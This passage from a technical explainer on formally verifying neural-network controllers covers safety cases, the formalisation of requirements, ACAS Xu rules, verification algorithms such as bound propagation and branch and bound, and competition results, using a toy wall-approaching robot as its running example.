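The best-known method for learned components is AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), also from York. It is mainly for supervised learning and has six stages: setting the scope, deriving safety requirements for the component, managing the data, training the model, verifying it, and deploying it. Each stage produces part of the argument and the evidence for it, and the verification evidence can include formal proofs as well as tests.

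AMLAS covers the machine-learning component, so its argument has to fit into a larger safety case for the whole machine. For the robot, AMLAS would provide much of the support for the claims about the network and the running program. The claim that v ≥ −2p keeps the robot in front of the wall belongs to the larger case.

AMLAS also calls for an argument, not included in the table, that the training data are good enough. A proof reduces the need for this argument. If the verifier has shown that v ≥ −2p at every distance from 0 to 10, that property holds regardless of the quality of the training data. The data still matter for everything the proof doesn't cover, such as whether the robot reaches the wall in a reasonable time.

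### Tools that build the argument from proofs

Engineers change their designs often, and updating a safety case by hand is slow and error-prone. Yan, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots*, automated much of the work. An engineer fills in a sentence template such as "When A occurs, B shall also be seen", and the software turns the sentence into a formula. A verification tool suited to the kind of requirement, such as PRISM for probabilities, checks the formula against a model of the robot's software. The software attaches the result to the matching claim in the safety case. When the model changes, engineers rerun the process, and the new result replaces the old one even if the check fails.

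Filling in a template takes engineers five to ten minutes per requirement, but saves them three to ten minutes of writing the formula and a minute or two of updating the safety case. The net saving for a new requirement is therefore small, and the main benefit comes when the model changes and the template stays the same.

Yan and colleagues tried the method on a mail-delivery robot, the high-voltage controller of a painting robot, a safety monitor for an underwater vehicle, and a robot that removes screws from laptops. Together these cases involved 12 formal properties. All four models were state machines, the largest with 25 states, and none contained a neural network.

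The cases also show how a true result can give weak support to the claim above it. The mail robot's top requirement is to deliver the mail, and one danger is an empty battery. PRISM confirmed that the probability of running out of power is below 0.5 at each of the eight offices. But a robot that ran out of power on every trip, equally often at each office, would also pass, because the probability at each office would be 0.125.

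The painting robot's controller has to set the voltage to zero when its 24-volt supply fails, since sparks could ignite the paint. The formula that Yan and colleagues checked only forbids the software from doing something else before it sets the voltage to zero. A program that froze when the supply failed and left the voltage on would pass. They acknowledge that formulas of this type don't require the response to ever happen, and they plan to add stronger checks. Their toolset can already test whether a program freezes, but they didn't use that test on this controller.

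In *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025) aimed to keep a safety case up to date throughout a system's life. Their example is a robot that measures radiation in a nuclear storage facility, slowing down at a warning level and stopping at a critical one. Whenever an engineer saves the property file, a plug-in reruns PRISM and rebuilds the corresponding part of the argument, with one sub-goal and one result for each property.

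The plan also includes runtime monitors that reopen a claim when one of its assumptions fails in operation. So far, Abeywickrama and colleagues have built only the design-time part, and they leave learned components to future work. One of their formulas has the same kind of gap as the painting robot's. They describe it as a guarantee that warning-level radiation always puts the robot into its slower mode, but it requires only that, at some point in the mission, the robot is in that mode while radiation is at the warning level. A robot that slowed down for the first warning and ignored the rest would satisfy it.

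These mismatches are a problem for automation because the tools attach a result to a claim without checking that the formula expresses that claim. Templates help because engineers then reuse formulas that others have examined, but the formula for the high-voltage controller came from such a template.

Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, studied a safety argument that does contain a network, which detects pedestrians and other obstacles for a valet-parking system. While the car drives, their software calculates a confidence score for the detector from conditions such as fog, rain and light. The score addresses the claim about the operating region, which a proof made in advance can't settle. But the network isn't a controller, and the evidence about it is a probability rather than a proof.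 None of these three projects put a proof about a learned controller into an assembled safety case.

### Does a safety case invite confirmation bias?

Nancy Leveson of MIT has argued that people who have to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. A well-known example is the safety case for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod, one of which caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The official review, led by Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the people who prepared the safety case missed serious dangers because they had assumed that the aircraft was safe after 30 years of flying.

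Reviewers don't always make up for this. An experienced practitioner told Rushby that, where the safety culture is weak, reviewers might accept almost any safety case after showing their diligence on minor details.

The usual reply is to search for defeaters and record the search, as Assurance 2.0 calls for. Bloomfield and Rushby consider the case finished only when the search has been thorough and no remaining doubt would change the decision. They also want each piece of evidence to count for the claim and against its opposite. The robot's dry-floor test drives are therefore weak evidence, because a robot that slips on wet floors would pass them too.

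One record for the robot might say that a technician found the distance sensor can be wrong by up to 10 centimetres either way. The engineers then subtract 15 centimetres from every reading, so that the robot stops at least 5 centimetres before the wall. Close to the wall, the corrected reading can be negative, so they also have to extend the proof to inputs below zero. A reviewer can check each step and ask why nobody found the error earlier.

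It is unclear how well this works in practice, because very little research has tested whether safety cases improve safety. A developer who wants the system to pass can also record only defeaters that are easy to refute. Recording defeaters is still worthwhile, because an outsider can see which objections are missing.

A formal verifier searches for a counterexample in the same way whatever the engineers hope to find, so bias has little influence on the claim that the network has the property. Bias has much more influence on the hazard list, the plant model and the operating region, where people have to think of the objections themselves. Rushby recommends that reviewers remove an assumption from the formal argument and see where the proof fails, which works only if somebody wrote the assumption down. For example, a reviewer who removes "the wall is fixed" from the robot's case would quickly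 see that a door opening towards the robot could hit it.

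## How is "safe" turned into something that can be proved?

A verifier works on formulas, so someone has to write each safety requirement as a formula before a proof can start. If the formula leaves out part of the requirement, even a correct proof won't cover that part.

### From a hazard to a formula

Fink and colleagues distinguish functional requirements, which describe what the system should achieve, from safety requirements, which describe what must never happen. A safety requirement that the temperature never go above 60°C translates almost directly into a formula, T(t) ≤ 60 for every time t. A functional requirement such as "the temperature should stabilize around 30°C" is harder to formalize, because someone has to decide how far from 30°C still counts as "around" and how soon the temperature has to get there.

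Fink and colleagues describe a workflow with three roles, taken from recent standards on machine learning in safety-critical systems. A safety engineer starts from a risk analysis and writes the high-level requirement. A control engineer turns it into a concrete specification, such as a temperature range the plant must stay in. A formal-methods expert then encodes the specification in the equations or logic that a verification tool accepts. The three use different vocabularies and often misunderstand each other, so the process usually takes several rounds.

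CERN's cooling-tower network shows what comes out at the end. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues wrote six properties for it. One is that in ventilation mode, the fan has to run at between 60 and 100% of full speed:

mode = ventilation ⇒ 60 ≤ fan speed ≤ 100

The network violated this rule. The engineers replayed a counterexample in a simulator of the industrial computer and saw the same fault there.

Another property is that the network selects a given mode, such as ventilation, for at least one input. Verifiers prove statements about all inputs, so the engineers try to prove the opposite, that no input leads to that mode. A counterexample shows that the network can select the mode, as intended. A proof would mean that the network never selects it, which may be a design error.

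The last step can introduce mistakes. The published code for the 60 to 100% rule is an assertion, a condition that must hold on every run, but it is missing a "not". As printed, it requires the fan speed to be outside the permitted range at all times, so a faultless network would fail it. It also gives ventilation the mode number 0, while the formula for another property uses 2. These may just be misprints, since the simulator confirmed a real fault, but a verifier would run on a wrong formula just as it would on the correct one.

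### One decision or a whole run

The fan-speed rule concerns a single decision. Fink and colleagues call such properties static, and most of them fit one pattern:

x ∈ X ⇒ f(x) ∈ Y

An input-output property requires the network's output f(x) to lie in a set Y for every input x in a set X, and it doesn't include the plant's law of motion. The 60°C limit on the water is a property over time, which Fink and colleagues call temporal. It requires the state to stay in a safe set at every step, and it depends on the plant as well as the network, so the water can overheat even when the fan obeys its speed rule.

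The robot's safety requirement is also a property over time: p(t) ≥ 0 for every t. The formula for the verifier covers only one cycle:

for every p from 0 to 10, p + 0.5 · f(p) ≥ 0

This is the rule v ≥ −2p from the safety case, rearranged so that the left side is the robot's next position. The output limit now depends on the input, which doesn't fit a fixed set Y. The usual trick is to add the law of motion to the network as one more layer, so that the output is the next position itself. For the robot, the extended network simplifies to

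p(next) = 0.5 · ReLU(p) + 0.5 · ReLU(p − 2)

Neither term can be negative, so the property holds.

Checking positions only at the end of each cycle is enough here, because the robot drives in a straight line between readings, but it may not be enough for aircraft. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, check once a second and count a near-collision only if the aircraft are too close at one of those checks. Two aircraft that approach head-on at 1,940 feet per second cross the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone in about half a second, so they could pass through it between two checks. Bak and Tran mention a standard fix, which is to enlarge the sets of states in the analysis.

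The robot's property also doesn't require the robot to move. A network that always outputs zero satisfies the property, so "gets close to the wall in reasonable time" needs its own formula.

### Rules written by hand

The simplest way to get a property is to have an expert write down what the controller should obviously do. Katz and colleagues wrote ten such rules, φ1 to φ10, for the ACAS Xu networks. In the three below, ρ is the distance to the intruder in feet, θ is the direction to it and ψ is its heading relative to the drone's own (both in radians), and speeds are in feet per second. The controller selects the advisory with the lowest score.

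| Rule | In words | Inputs X | Required output Y | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ2 | If the intruder is far away and much slower, "clear of conflict" is never the worst option. | ρ ≥ 55,947.691; v_own ≥ 1,145; v_int ≤ 60 | "Clear of conflict" does not have the highest score. | Failed on 35 of 36 networks |
| φ3 | If the intruder is straight ahead and approaching, the network never outputs "clear of conflict". | 1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800; −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06; ψ ≥ 3.10; v_own ≥ 980; v_int ≥ 960 | "Clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score. | Proved on all 42 networks tested |
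| φ8 | With a large vertical separation and a previous "weak left", the network outputs "weak left" or "clear of conflict". | ρ ≤ 60,760; −π ≤ θ ≤ −0.75π; −0.1 ≤ ψ ≤ 0.1; both speeds from 600 to 1,200 | "Weak left" or "clear of conflict" has the lowest score. | Failed on the one network tested |

The two failures had different causes. Katz and colleagues later judged the φ2 result acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away, so the fault was in the rule. With φ8, the network disagreed with the lookup table, and the researchers planned to retrain the network. A counterexample shows only that the rule and the network disagree, so a person has to decide which one to fix.

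The successful proof of φ3 does not show that the drone will avoid the intruder. At the speeds in the rule, the aircraft close at about 1,940 feet per second or more, so they meet in under a second. In that time, the strongest turn moves the drone only about 22 feet sideways, and passing within 500 feet counts as a near mid-air collision. If the two aircraft are at the same height, no advisory can prevent a near mid-air collision. The rule is still a sensible check on the network, but whether the drone avoids the intruder depends on what the network advised many seconds earlier.

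Bak and Tran point out that proving a network follows rules about single decisions doesn't prove that it avoids collisions, because the aircraft's response and later advisories also matter. They analysed the closed loop under generous assumptions, with perfect sensors, instant compliance with every advisory and an intruder that flies straight. Even so, they found encounters in which the original networks let the aircraft get too close.

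Translating a good rule into a tool's input format can obscure or change it. CAISAR is a tool that passes one specification to several verifiers. Its tutorial *Functional properties of ACAS-Xu* converts φ3's range of 1,500 to 1,800 feet to −0.3035 to −0.2986, because the ACAS Xu networks use rescaled inputs. A reviewer who knows aircraft would not recognise those numbers. The tutorial's text and code also define "not the lowest score" differently. The text lets "clear of conflict" tie for the lowest score, but the code doesn't.

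The main criticism of the ten rules is that nobody derived them from the official requirements. *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* objects that they have no explicit link to the avoidance standard and are not enough for certification. The values in φ2 support this criticism. The distance of 55,947.691 feet is exactly 0.6 on the network's internal scale, and the two speed limits are 0.45 and −0.45, so the researchers seem to have picked round numbers on that scale. Their aim was to show that a verifier could handle networks of this size, and φ8 did expose a real fault, but a safety case would have to justify using these ten rules and no others.

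### Agreement with a trusted controller

A supervised controller usually has an expert to compare it with, so the property to prove can be that the two agree. *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* treats the lookup table as the requirement, since the table is part of the standard. It divides the input space into boxes whose corners are neighbouring grid points of the table. Within each box, the network must give only advisories that the table gives at one of the corners. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, argue that earlier proofs gave strong guarantees for selected properties but did not prove full agreement with the table, and they check this agreement at every grid point.

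Requiring the network to agree with the table covers the whole input space, and engineers don't have to think of rules. But a network that copied the table perfectly would also have the near-collisions the table had in simulation.

Where the output is a number, such as a velocity, the engineers also have to choose a tolerance, and a tight one doesn't guarantee safety. Suppose the robot's network may differ from its human driver by at most 0.1 metres per second. At 5 centimetres from the wall, the driver sets −0.05, so the network may set −0.15. At that velocity, the robot would be 2.5 centimetres past the wall half a second later. A network that always drives at half the driver's speed would be safe but would fail the comparison badly.

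### Conditions calculated from the physics

The third source is the law of motion, which engineers use to calculate which actions keep the plant out of the state they want to avoid. The robot's rule comes from this kind of calculation. So does the condition Prebet and colleagues used for highway cars, which requires that the car can still stop after one more control cycle. For aircraft, the exact boundary between safe and unsafe advisories is curved, but most verifiers need straight boundaries. Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues therefore approximate the safe regions with linear boundaries in *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions*.

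Cong Liu, Darren Cofer and Denis Osipychev used the physics in 2023 to examine a Boeing collision-avoidance network, which had already flown in a controlled experiment with two light aircraft. It had to keep the aircraft at least 2,000 metres from an intruder. They asked what happens exactly at that distance. The gap between the aircraft changes at the rate

v_int · cos α − v_own · cos φ

where α and φ are the angles between the line joining the aircraft and the headings of the intruder and of the controlled aircraft. The gap must not shrink, so this rate must not be negative. If the speeds are equal, the condition becomes cos α ≥ cos φ. Because the cosine falls steadily from 0 to 180 degrees, that is the same as φ ≥ α, which is linear and easy to verify.

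The analysis covered only situations in which the network could still keep the gap to the intruder from shrinking, given the turn limit of 3 degrees per second. There were violations at every intruder position sampled from 0 to 180 degrees. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) lists as unintended behaviour that the aircraft does not turn away from an incoming intruder at the minimum distance. The network did turn the aircraft away, as expected, from a close intruder flying in the same direction.

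These violations are losses of a 2,000-metre margin, which is far from a collision. The network was also trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator that probably seldom produced such borderline situations. The result still matters for a safety case because the condition follows directly from the separation requirement, so nobody can dismiss the counterexamples as the result of a badly chosen rule, as Katz and colleagues could with φ2. The condition's weak point is its physics, because φ ≥ α is wrong if the speeds differ.

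### Why local robustness is not safety

Many published proofs concern local robustness, a property that comes from none of these sources. A network is locally robust at an input x if its decision stays the same for every input whose values each differ from those of x by at most δ. Katz and colleagues tested this at five points on one ACAS Xu network. At one point, the advisory stayed the same for δ = 0.025 but not for δ = 0.05.

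Local robustness is popular because it needs no knowledge of the application, but without that knowledge it can't show that a decision is right. A robot network that always outputs −2 is robust at every distance, but it drives the robot into the wall. Conversely, no controller that chooses between options can be robust at the point where it switches. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues use their robustness counterexamples to map the borders between the cooling tower's modes, so that an engineer can check whether those borders are plausible.

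A network that fails a robustness check can still be making the right decision. Kouvaros, Kyono and colleagues, in *Formal Analysis of Neural Network-based Systems in the Aircraft Domain*, tested another Boeing network, which decides whether an aircraft should abort its landing because of a vehicle on the ground. With the largest input changes they tried, the decision could flip in 5 of 50 situations that had led to a collision. They suspect that the changes turned some collision courses into harmless ones, on which the aircraft should continue landing.

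Robustness is useful when it accounts for a known error. If the robot's sensor can be wrong by 10 centimetres, the engineers need to prove that the robot stays in front of the wall for every reading within 10 centimetres of the true distance, even if the velocity differs between those readings.

### Why a camera image has no simple formula

All the formulas so far rely on inputs with a physical meaning, so "the intruder is straight ahead" can be written as a range for θ. If the robot had a camera instead of a distance sensor, X would have to contain every image the camera could take from p metres, in any light and with any wall pattern. Nobody can write that set as a list of inequalities on pixels.

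Kouvaros and colleagues had this problem with a Boeing network that classifies obstacles in images of 255 by 255 pixels with three colour values each, or 195,075 numbers. They instead checked local robustness around 20 images. With changes of up to 0.0001 per value, the verifier proved all 20 robust. At 0.001, it proved 6, found counterexamples for 2 and reached the two-hour limit on each of the other 12. At 0.01, it proved none and found counterexamples for 10.

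Even 20 successful proofs would provide little evidence of safety, because the researchers chose only images that the network had classified correctly, and its overall error rate was about 30%. They call for richer specifications for perception and point to early work on changes in contrast or saturation.

Cofer also considers perception the hardest application to verify, because the networks are large and their requirements are hard to state. For safety-critical aircraft functions, Cofer suggests starting with networks that have a few well-defined sensor inputs, each a single number with a known minimum and maximum. The ACAS Xu networks and the robot's network fit that description.

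## How can a verifier check every possible input of a network?

A verifier calculates with whole ranges of inputs at once. It can't run the network on every input, because even the robot's single distance has infinitely many values between 0 and 10. Calculating with ranges works well for ReLU networks because the output is a linear formula on each flat piece of the graph. But a network can have an enormous number of pieces, which makes verification difficult.

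### Why the pieces multiply

A ReLU is *active* when its input is positive and *inactive* when it outputs zero. Once the setting of every ReLU is known, the whole network reduces to one linear formula. The robot's network has two ReLUs and therefore four combinations of settings:

| ReLU(p) | ReLU(p − 2) | Where it occurs | Velocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| inactive | inactive | p below 0, behind the wall | 0 |
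| active | inactive | p from 0 to 2 | −p |
| active | active | p above 2 | −2 |
| inactive | active | nowhere, since p can't be both below 0 and above 2 | – |

Each ReLU is either active or inactive, so a network with n ReLUs has 2^n combinations of these states. For the 300 ReLUs of an ACAS Xu network, that is about 2 × 10^90.

Many combinations, like the last one in the table, never occur, but the number that do can still grow exponentially with depth. For example, a layer might compute 2 · ReLU(x) − 4 · ReLU(x − 0.5). As x goes from 0 to 1, the output rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, which makes two linear pieces. An identical second layer splits each piece in two, making four. Ten such layers contain only 20 ReLUs but produce 1,024 pieces.

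Katz and colleagues proved that checking a property of a ReLU network is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows an algorithm that stays fast on every network as networks grow. Their proof turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. The puzzle is a list of conditions, each of which requires at least one of three statements to be true, and the question is whether all the conditions can hold together. If q is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one, a single ReLU can check each condition:

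y = 1 − ReLU(1 − (q1 + q2 + q3))

Here y is 1 if at least one of the statements is true and 0 if none is. The network adds up the y's, and the puzzle has a solution exactly when the sum can reach the number of conditions. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore solve every such puzzle quickly. Trained controllers are usually much easier to verify than these artificial networks, and verifiers exploit that.

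### Pushing a range through the network

The cheapest method, *bound propagation*, replaces each number in the network with a range that is certain to contain it. For a weighted sum, the lower end comes from the lower ends of the terms with positive weights and the upper ends of the terms with negative weights. Call the robot's two neurons a = ReLU(p) and b = ReLU(p − 2). The ranges are then:

| Quantity | Calculated range | True range |
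|---|---|---|
| p | 0 to 10 | 0 to 10 |
| a = ReLU(p) | 0 to 10 | 0 to 10 |
| b = ReLU(p − 2) | 0 to 8 | 0 to 8 |
| v = −a + b | −10 to 8 | −2 to 0 |
| next position = p + 0.5 · v | −5 to 14 | 0 to 9 |

The calculated range includes positions behind the wall, so the property remains undecided. The method treats a and b as if they were independent. A velocity of −10 requires a = 10 and b = 0, so the robot would have to be 10 metres from the wall and within 2 metres of it at the same time.

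Plain intervals are sound, because the true values always lie inside the calculated range, but not complete, because that range can be too wide to give an answer.

A better method keeps the formulas in p for as long as possible. Since p is never negative in the operating region, a is always active and simply equals p. The next position becomes

p + 0.5 · (−p + b) = 0.5 · p + 0.5 · b

and only b still has a kink. The verifier encloses b between two straight lines. The upper line joins the ends of its graph and is 0.8 · p. The lower line can be s · (p − 2) for any slope s from 0 to 1, since b is never below any of these lines. With s = 1, the next position is at least p − 1, which is −1 at the wall and decides nothing. With s = 0, it is at least 0.5 · p, which is never negative, so the property holds.

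The choice of slope can therefore decide whether a proof succeeds. The verifier α,β-CROWN adjusts the slopes automatically to get the tightest bounds. It does this on a graphics processor, which makes it fast enough for networks with millions of weights. It won the annual contest between verifiers described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

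The bounds also depend on how the network is written. The previous section simplified the same next position to 0.5 · ReLU(p) + 0.5 · ReLU(p − 2), and plain intervals give exactly 0 to 9 for that form. The competition benchmark Relusplitter rewrites networks into equivalent ones that are harder to verify.

### Splitting into cases

In a larger network, every ReLU that could be either active or inactive leaves a gap between its two lines, and the gaps add up from layer to layer. When the bounds become too loose, the verifier splits the problem. For the robot, the natural split is at p = 2, where b switches on:

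- For p from 0 to 2, b is 0 and the next position is 0.5 · p, which lies between 0 and 1.
- For p from 2 to 10, b is p − 2 and the next position is p − 1, which lies between 1 and 9.

Neither case contains a position behind the wall, so the property holds for the whole range. The bounds are exact because b is linear in each case.

*Branch and bound* automates this. The verifier keeps a list of open cases and calculates bounds for each. If the bounds prove the property, it closes the case. If a trial input in the case violates the property, the verifier stops and returns that input as a counterexample. Otherwise it splits the case in two and puts both halves on the list.

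A verifier can split the range of an input, or it can split a ReLU into its active and inactive cases. Splitting inputs works best when there are few of them. Halving the range of each of the five ACAS Xu inputs makes 32 boxes, while doing the same for an image with 3,072 input values would make 2^3072.

Splitting inputs doesn't always lead to an answer either. Suppose the verifier applies plain intervals to the strip from 0 to w metres, with w no greater than 2. The velocity then lies between −w and 0, so the calculated next position can be as low as −0.5 · w, which is negative however narrow the strip is. Plain intervals can only prove safety where there is some margin, and the robot's safety margin shrinks to zero at the wall.

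Splitting ReLUs always ends, because a network has finitely many of them. Once all of them are fixed, the network is linear within each case, and a standard algorithm for linear constraints can settle that case exactly. Branch and bound on ReLUs is therefore both sound and complete. This argument doesn't apply to a network with a smooth activation function, such as the tanh network for the impact wrench, because it has no linear pieces. Verifiers can still enclose tanh between straight lines and split its range, which is sound but may never reach an answer.

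Ladner and colleagues' results give a rough idea of how much splitting adds. One entrant, SuperSimple, searches for a counterexample and then computes a single round of bounds with adjusted slopes, without splitting. It proved 544 properties, against 1,982 for α,β-CROWN. SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor, so part of the difference comes from the hardware.

### Exact solving

The other approach gives the whole problem to a general solver. The verifier writes the network, and the condition that the property fails, as a set of constraints, and the solver checks whether any input satisfies them all. Any such input is a counterexample, and if there is none, the property holds.

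*Mixed-integer linear programming* (MILP) solves linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. For each undecided ReLU, the verifier adds a variable d that is 1 if the ReLU is active and 0 if it is inactive. For the robot's second neuron, the constraints are

b ≥ 0, b ≥ p − 2, b ≤ 8 · d, b ≤ p − 2 + 2 · (1 − d)

The constraints force b to be 0 if d is 0, and p − 2 if d is 1. The constants 8 and 2 are there because p − 2 ranges from −2 to 8. Larger constants would also be correct but usually slow the solver down, so good bounds help here too. The next position is 0.5 · p + 0.5 · b, and neither p nor b can be negative, so the solver finds no solution with a next position below zero. Kouvaros and colleagues used this method for the Boeing networks.

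*Satisfiability modulo theories* (SMT) solvers combine logical reasoning with arithmetic. One of them, Katz and colleagues' Reluplex, extends the simplex method, a classic algorithm for linear constraints. It represents each ReLU's input and output as separate variables and lets their values temporarily violate the ReLU function. It repairs these violations one at a time, and splits a ReLU into its active and inactive cases only after repairing it five times. On the ACAS Xu networks, it often needed to split only about 10% of the ReLUs.

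| Method | Sound | Complete for ReLU networks |
|---|---|---|
| Plain intervals | Yes | No |
| Linear bounds | Yes | No |
| Branch and bound on ReLUs | Yes | Yes |
| MILP | Yes | Yes |
| SMT, such as Reluplex | Yes | Yes |
| Sampling inputs | No | No |

These entries describe the mathematics, and a program can still fall short of it through rounding errors or bugs.

The last row is there because some tools only sample inputs but still return "holds". *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) includes one such tool, SobolBox, which estimates a network's highest and lowest outputs from well-spread sample points. Its developer describes its positive answers as "high-confidence but unsound". On a benchmark of 100 networks built from 3-SAT puzzles with known answers, SobolBox answered 10 correctly, and the organisers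 penalised 33 of its other answers. Three other tools answered all 100 correctly.

### How large a network can a verifier handle?

In 2017, the ACAS Xu networks were at the limit of what verifiers could check. Katz and colleagues first tried eight easy queries on general-purpose solvers, with a four-hour limit per query. Two SMT solvers solved none, two others solved two each, and the MILP solver Gurobi solved three. Their own solver, Reluplex, solved all eight, taking at most 93 seconds per query.

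The ten safety rules were much harder, and Reluplex needed hours or days for some of them:

| Rule | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| φ1 | 45 | 41 proved, 4 unfinished | 110 hours |
| φ3 | 42 | all proved | 8 hours |
| φ6 | 1 | proved | 50 hours |
| φ7 | 1 | unfinished | – |
| φ8 | 1 | counterexample | 11 hours |

For φ1, Reluplex made about 1.5 million case splits across all the networks, a tiny fraction of the 2^300 combinations in a single network.

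Eight years later, the same ten rules had become a routine benchmark. It has 186 instances, each pairing one rule with one network, and a verifier gets 116 seconds per instance. In 2025, three tools solved all 186, including φ7, by proving 139 and finding counterexamples to the other 47. One of them, nnenum, doesn't use a graphics processor. Some of the progress comes from faster computers, but most of it probably comes from better bounds and splitting.

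The results for other networks show that the number of weights is a poor guide to difficulty:

| Network in the 2025 competition | Inputs | Weights | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a drone controller | 6 | 275 | 80 of 80 |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Aircraft taxiing with a camera | 4 | 203,000 | 60 of 60 |
| Small vision transformers | 3,072 | 68,000–76,000 | 125 of 200 |
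| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 3,072 | 2.5–3.8 million | 129 of 200 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 150,528 | 138 million | 18 of 18 |

VGG-16, the largest network, was fully solved, but transformers with about 70,000 weights were not. Some of the VGG-16 properties let only one pixel vary, which leaves most ReLUs in one setting. The transformer and CIFAR-100 properties let every pixel vary a little, and the α,β-CROWN team, which proposed both benchmarks, had already removed instances that a simple method could prove.

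The taxiing network's developers worked around the camera problem from the previous section by joining the controller to a second network that generates runway images. The combined network has only four inputs, two for the aircraft's position and heading and two that change the scene. A proof covers every image the generator can produce, but a real camera may capture images that it can't.

In 2026, the main part of the competition had 3,373 instances. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of them, or 94%, each on a rented machine with one graphics processor. Vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108. The 94% slightly overstates the field's progress, because 1,080 of the instances concern small sentence classifiers with 30 inputs. In a separate test on image classifiers trained to be easy to verify, α,β-CROWN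 ran out of time on about 5% of 60,000 properties, even with a limit of 1,000 seconds for each. For the worst network, it ran out of time on 14%.

Most of the controllers described so far are well within this range. CERN's cooling-tower network has only 32 hidden neurons. Boeing's landing network has eight inputs and two hidden layers of 128 neurons. Kouvaros and colleagues answered each robustness query about it in less than a second, but those queries covered only small neighbourhoods of known inputs. Prebet and colleagues needed 1.9 hours for a highway network with 32 hidden neurons, because they checked the whole operating region against the laws of motion and collected every unsafe region instead of stopping at the first.

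For a safety case, this suggests choosing a network that is easy to verify. A controller with a handful of inputs and a few hundred ReLUs will probably get an answer for each property within minutes, while one that reads camera images may get none. Running more than one verifier also helps. *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification* found that the best verifiers each solved many instances that the others missed.

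Engineers also need to know which method a tool used. For large networks, NNV, another entrant, can switch to a statistical method that gives only probabilistic guarantees. In 2025, it reported 190 of the 200 CIFAR-100 properties as proved. When the organisers accepted counterexamples with a tiny numerical tolerance, 19 of those answers were wrong.

### From counterexample to retraining

When a counterexample reveals an error in the network rather than the rule, the usual repair is to add the counterexample to the training data with the correct label and retrain. Kouvaros and colleagues suggest this for Boeing's image network.

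Supervised controllers suit this method because the expert can supply the label. For example, the faulty robot network set a velocity of −3 in a band half a millimetre wide, just above 1.4 metres. A verifier might return p = 1.4002, from which the robot would end up 10 centimetres behind the wall. The driver's velocity at that distance is about −1.4, so the engineers add the pair (1.4002, −1.4) to the training data. A single pair may not be enough, since the new network could be right at 1.4002 and still wrong at 1.4004. Adding many points from in and around the band is better. Some tools help by calculating the complete set of inputs that violate a property.

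After that, the engineers have to run every proof again, because a repair in one place can break a property that the old network satisfied. Suppose that retraining changes the weight on the robot's first neuron from −1 to −1.1:

v = −1.1 · ReLU(p) + ReLU(p − 2)

The robot still can't pass the wall. Within 2 metres, its next position is 0.45 · p, and beyond that it is 0.95 · p − 1, which is at least 0.9. But the old network was also proved never to drive the robot faster than 2 metres per second, and the new one breaks that limit by setting a velocity of −3 at 10 metres. Neither the proof about the wall nor a test at 1.4 metres would have revealed this.

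The new proof attempt may also fail and return another counterexample, and nothing guarantees that repeated retraining will end. In practice, it can work. One competition benchmark contains networks that certify which states of a control system are safe, in initial and fine-tuned versions. In 2025, α,β-CROWN proved the properties for six of the twelve networks and found counterexamples for the other six. That would fit the fine-tuned versions passing and the initial ones failing.

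Engineers can also train a network to be easier to verify. Interval and set-based training push whole ranges of inputs through the network and adjust the weights to keep the output ranges narrow. The proof then starts from tighter bounds, but engineers still have to verify the final weights.

For a network the size of ACAS Xu, repeating every proof is simpler than showing only that the new network stays close to the old one. All 186 instances at 116 seconds each take at most six hours, whereas a query that compares the two networks contains both, and so twice as many ReLUs. Katz and colleagues faced the same doubling when they compared two copies of one network, and they succeeded only with small networks. Verifiers may get better at such queries, since the 2026 competition introduced a file format in which one property can refer to several networks.

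## How does a proof about the network become a proof about the whole system?

A verifier's result covers one decision at a time, but a safety case must cover every decision the controller will make. A controller can make a series of decisions that each look safe and still reach a state where no safe decision remains.

Once the robot has momentum, its controller can satisfy a safety rule on every cycle so far and still make a collision unavoidable. Suppose the controller can't set the velocity directly and only chooses, every 0.5 seconds, between holding the current speed and braking at 1 metre per second squared. The robot is 3 metres from the wall and moving towards it at 2 metres per second, and the engineers require that no single cycle carry it past the wall. Holding the speed for two cycles satisfies the rule both times and leaves the robot 1 metre from the wall. But stopping from 2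 metres per second takes 2 metres, so even if the robot brakes from then on, it hits the wall at about 1.4 metres per second.

A proof has to rule out that second decision, either by covering more than one cycle or by using a stronger condition than "still in front of the wall". Engineers have three main ways to do this.

| Method | What it proves | For how long | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reachable sets | No run from the chosen starting states enters an unsafe state. | Usually a fixed number of seconds | Computing time, which grows quickly with the size of the starting region |
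| Barrier functions | The system never crosses a boundary that separates it from the unsafe states. | Unlimited | Finding a suitable function and checking it together with the plant |
| Control envelopes | The network only makes decisions that an earlier proof already covers. | Unlimited | Proving the envelope, which takes an expert |

### Reachable sets

The reachable set contains every state the closed loop can reach from the chosen starting states. No algorithm can compute it exactly for every plant with nonlinear dynamics, so tools compute a larger set that is guaranteed to contain it. If the larger set contains no unsafe state, the system is safe. If it does contain one, the result is inconclusive, because the real system may never reach that state.

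The calculation repeats two steps in every cycle. A network verifier first bounds the actions the network can choose from any state in the current set. A set-based simulator then applies the plant's law of motion to the whole set under all those actions, and the result is the starting set for the next cycle.

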